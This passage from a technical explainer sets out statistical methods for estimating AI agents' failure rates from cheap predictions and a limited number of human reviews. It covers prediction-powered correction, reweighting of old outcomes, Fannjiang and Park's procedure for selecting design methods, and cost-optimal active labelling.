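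Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. The multiplier rose when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

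The limit does not apply when the judge can check for a mistake more reliably than the agent can avoid making it. A program that compares a database before and after a run may detect deleted records almost perfectly, even if the agent often deletes them. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the maximum rises to 2/ε. A company would therefore do better to build a specialised checker for each kind of harm than to ask a general model whether anything went wrong.

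### What the labelled cases have to be

The correction is valid only if the labelled cases show what errors the predictor makes when the winner is in use. So the labelled cases must be runs of the winner, the company must draw them at random from the same source as the unlabelled cases, and reviewers must judge them correctly. If reviewers look only at runs that users complained about, the correction will reflect only the predictor's errors on those runs. The corrected estimate will also leave out any kind of failure that reviewers overlook.

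The predictor must also be independent of the labelled outcomes. Song and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", training the predictor on the same cases that later correct it. The predictor will look more accurate on those cases than on others, so the interval will be too narrow. If the company has no other training data, it can use a form of cross-fitting, predicting each fifth of the labelled cases with a model trained on the rest.

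The correction can fail completely if the labelled cases come from other designs. In the running example, the search predictor's errors average zero over the 1,000 designs, but it underestimates the winner's rate by an average of 5.2 points. If the company spent its 3,000 trials on 100 randomly chosen designs, 30 trials each, the average difference between outcome and prediction would be about zero, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The company would then leave the winner's predicted 3.9% almost unchanged and report it with confidence, although the true rate averages 9.1%.

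### Reweighting old outcomes

Old outcomes can sometimes still be useful if the company reweights them. Augmented inverse probability weighting, a method from the 1990s, adjusts the correction for the difference between the old cases and the new ones:

estimate = average f on the winner's cases + average of w(y − f) on the old cases

where w is how often the winner produces a case like this one, divided by how often the old design did. Without the predictions, this is plain inverse probability weighting, which Bastani and colleagues call the gold standard when the old decisions were random. Good predictions reduce its variance, and bad ones don't bias it. Two of the refugee-matching estimates described earlier combined predictions and outcomes in this way. The basic prediction-powered estimate is the special case in which every case has the same chance of being labelled.

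The method assumes that a given case has the same chance of failure whichever design produced it. It also requires that the old design sometimes did each thing the winner does. Suppose the winner deletes files in 20% of its runs and the old design did so in 1%. Each old run with a deletion gets a weight of 20 and each other run a weight of 0.81, so 3,000 old trials give only about as much information as 650 new ones. If the old design never deleted files, there are no outcomes from such runs to reweight, and the estimate for them depends entirely on the predictor.

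Reweighting is much harder for agents that take many steps, because each run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If the winner is twice as likely as the old design to take each of 20 actions, the weight for that run is about a million. Reweighting is therefore most promising for small changes, such as a stricter safety filter on the same agent, and least useful for an unusual winner from a wide search.

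### Choosing a design method from held-out labels

*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) applies the same kind of weighting to a search for new molecules. Its design algorithms propose molecules that a predictive model scores highly, and each algorithm has settings that control how far its proposals stray from previously measured molecules. The user sets a target, such as a minimum for the average true value of the proposed molecules. For each setting, the procedure averages the predictions for the new molecules, corrects that average with weighted errors from held-out measurements, and tests whether the result meets the target. It applies a Bonferroni correction and returns every setting that passes, which may be none.

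The task in the first experiment was to design variants of a protein called GB1 that bind strongly to an antibody. Earlier researchers had measured all 160,000 variants at four positions, so Fannjiang and Park could check their results against the true values. They also knew the exact probability of each variant under each setting. They compared 101 settings, using 5,000 measurements to train the predictive model and another 5,000 for the correction, and allowed a 10% chance of selecting any setting that missed the target.

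Selecting by predictions alone went wrong in every run for most targets, even though the model was trained on all 10,000 measurements. The corrected procedure went wrong in fewer than 10% of runs for every target. It also selected at least one setting in every run for all but the most ambitious targets.

The second experiment compared 78 combinations of algorithm, settings and model for designing RNA molecules. It was harder because nobody knew the probabilities, so Fannjiang and Park estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell new designs from measured ones. The average measured value was 0.28. Once the target rose above 0.32, the error rate exceeded the allowed 10%, although the wrongly selected combinations usually came close to the target. Selecting by predictions alone was again wrong in every run for much of the range of targets.

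*Is novelty predictable?* (2023) explains that estimated weights are fragile because their variance grows as the new designs move away from the measured ones. When the weights are known, this growing variance makes Fannjiang and Park's procedure conservative, and it tends to select nothing when the new designs are too far from the measured ones.

A company could use this approach to choose among training recipes or search methods, but it would rarely know how likely an open-ended search was to produce a given agent. The guarantee also applies only to the average of the designs a method produces, so a single chosen design would still need its own trials.

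### Choosing which cases to label

Random labelling wastes some reviews on cases where the predictor is almost certainly right. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposed using the predictor to decide which cases people should label, while keeping the final estimate valid. The company gives each case a probability π of review, which can depend on the case but must be above zero. A case without a review counts as f, and a reviewed case counts as

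f + (y − f)/π

If a case has a 10% chance of review, its error counts ten times when it is reviewed, which makes up for the nine times out of ten when it isn't. The average of these values is unbiased.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best probabilities for a fixed budget. If every case has the same chance of review, the best rate is

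π = √( (cost of a prediction / cost of a review) × E / (Var(y) − E) )

where E is the predictor's average squared error. The formula applies when E is clearly smaller than Var(y); otherwise the company should review everything. With the judge from the first example and a prediction that costs 1% as much as a review, the best rate is about 9%. A budget worth 3,000 reviews then pays for about 30,000 runs and 2,700 reviews, which together are as accurate as about 5,500 reviews alone.

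If the predictor is less reliable on some cases than on others, the probability of labelling each case should be proportional to the predictor's typical error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Researchers tested this rule on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The estimate reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. The expensive rater in this test was itself an AI model, which gave ten verdicts per comparison. This result relied on settings learned from comparisons of other models, and the gain was smaller when the researchers had to label the first 200 cases in full to learn the settings. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, varying the probability was only slightly better than using the best constant one, because the predictor's stated uncertainty varied little between cases.

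Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a model smaller than the one under test could choose the cases without being retrained during the test. Most earlier methods were built for classification and fail when models write open-ended answers, according to *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which proposes a method for such answers.

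For a design that wins a large search, the danger is that the predictor is confident and wrong. Suppose the predictor confidently approves 500 failures among 100,000 runs. If the company reviews such runs with a probability of 1%, it will find about five of them, count each as 100, and estimate their rate at 0.5%, give or take 0.22 percentage points. If it spread 3,000 reviews evenly over all the runs, a rate of 3%, it would find about 15, and the margin would be 0.13 points. The company should therefore set a minimum probability of review, not far below 3%, that applies even to runs that look safe.

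The company can adjust the other review probabilities as it learns. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines predictions with betting tests like the one described earlier, so the company can improve both the predictor and the choice of cases during the test. The outcomes used to set each prediction and review probability must then come only from earlier cases.
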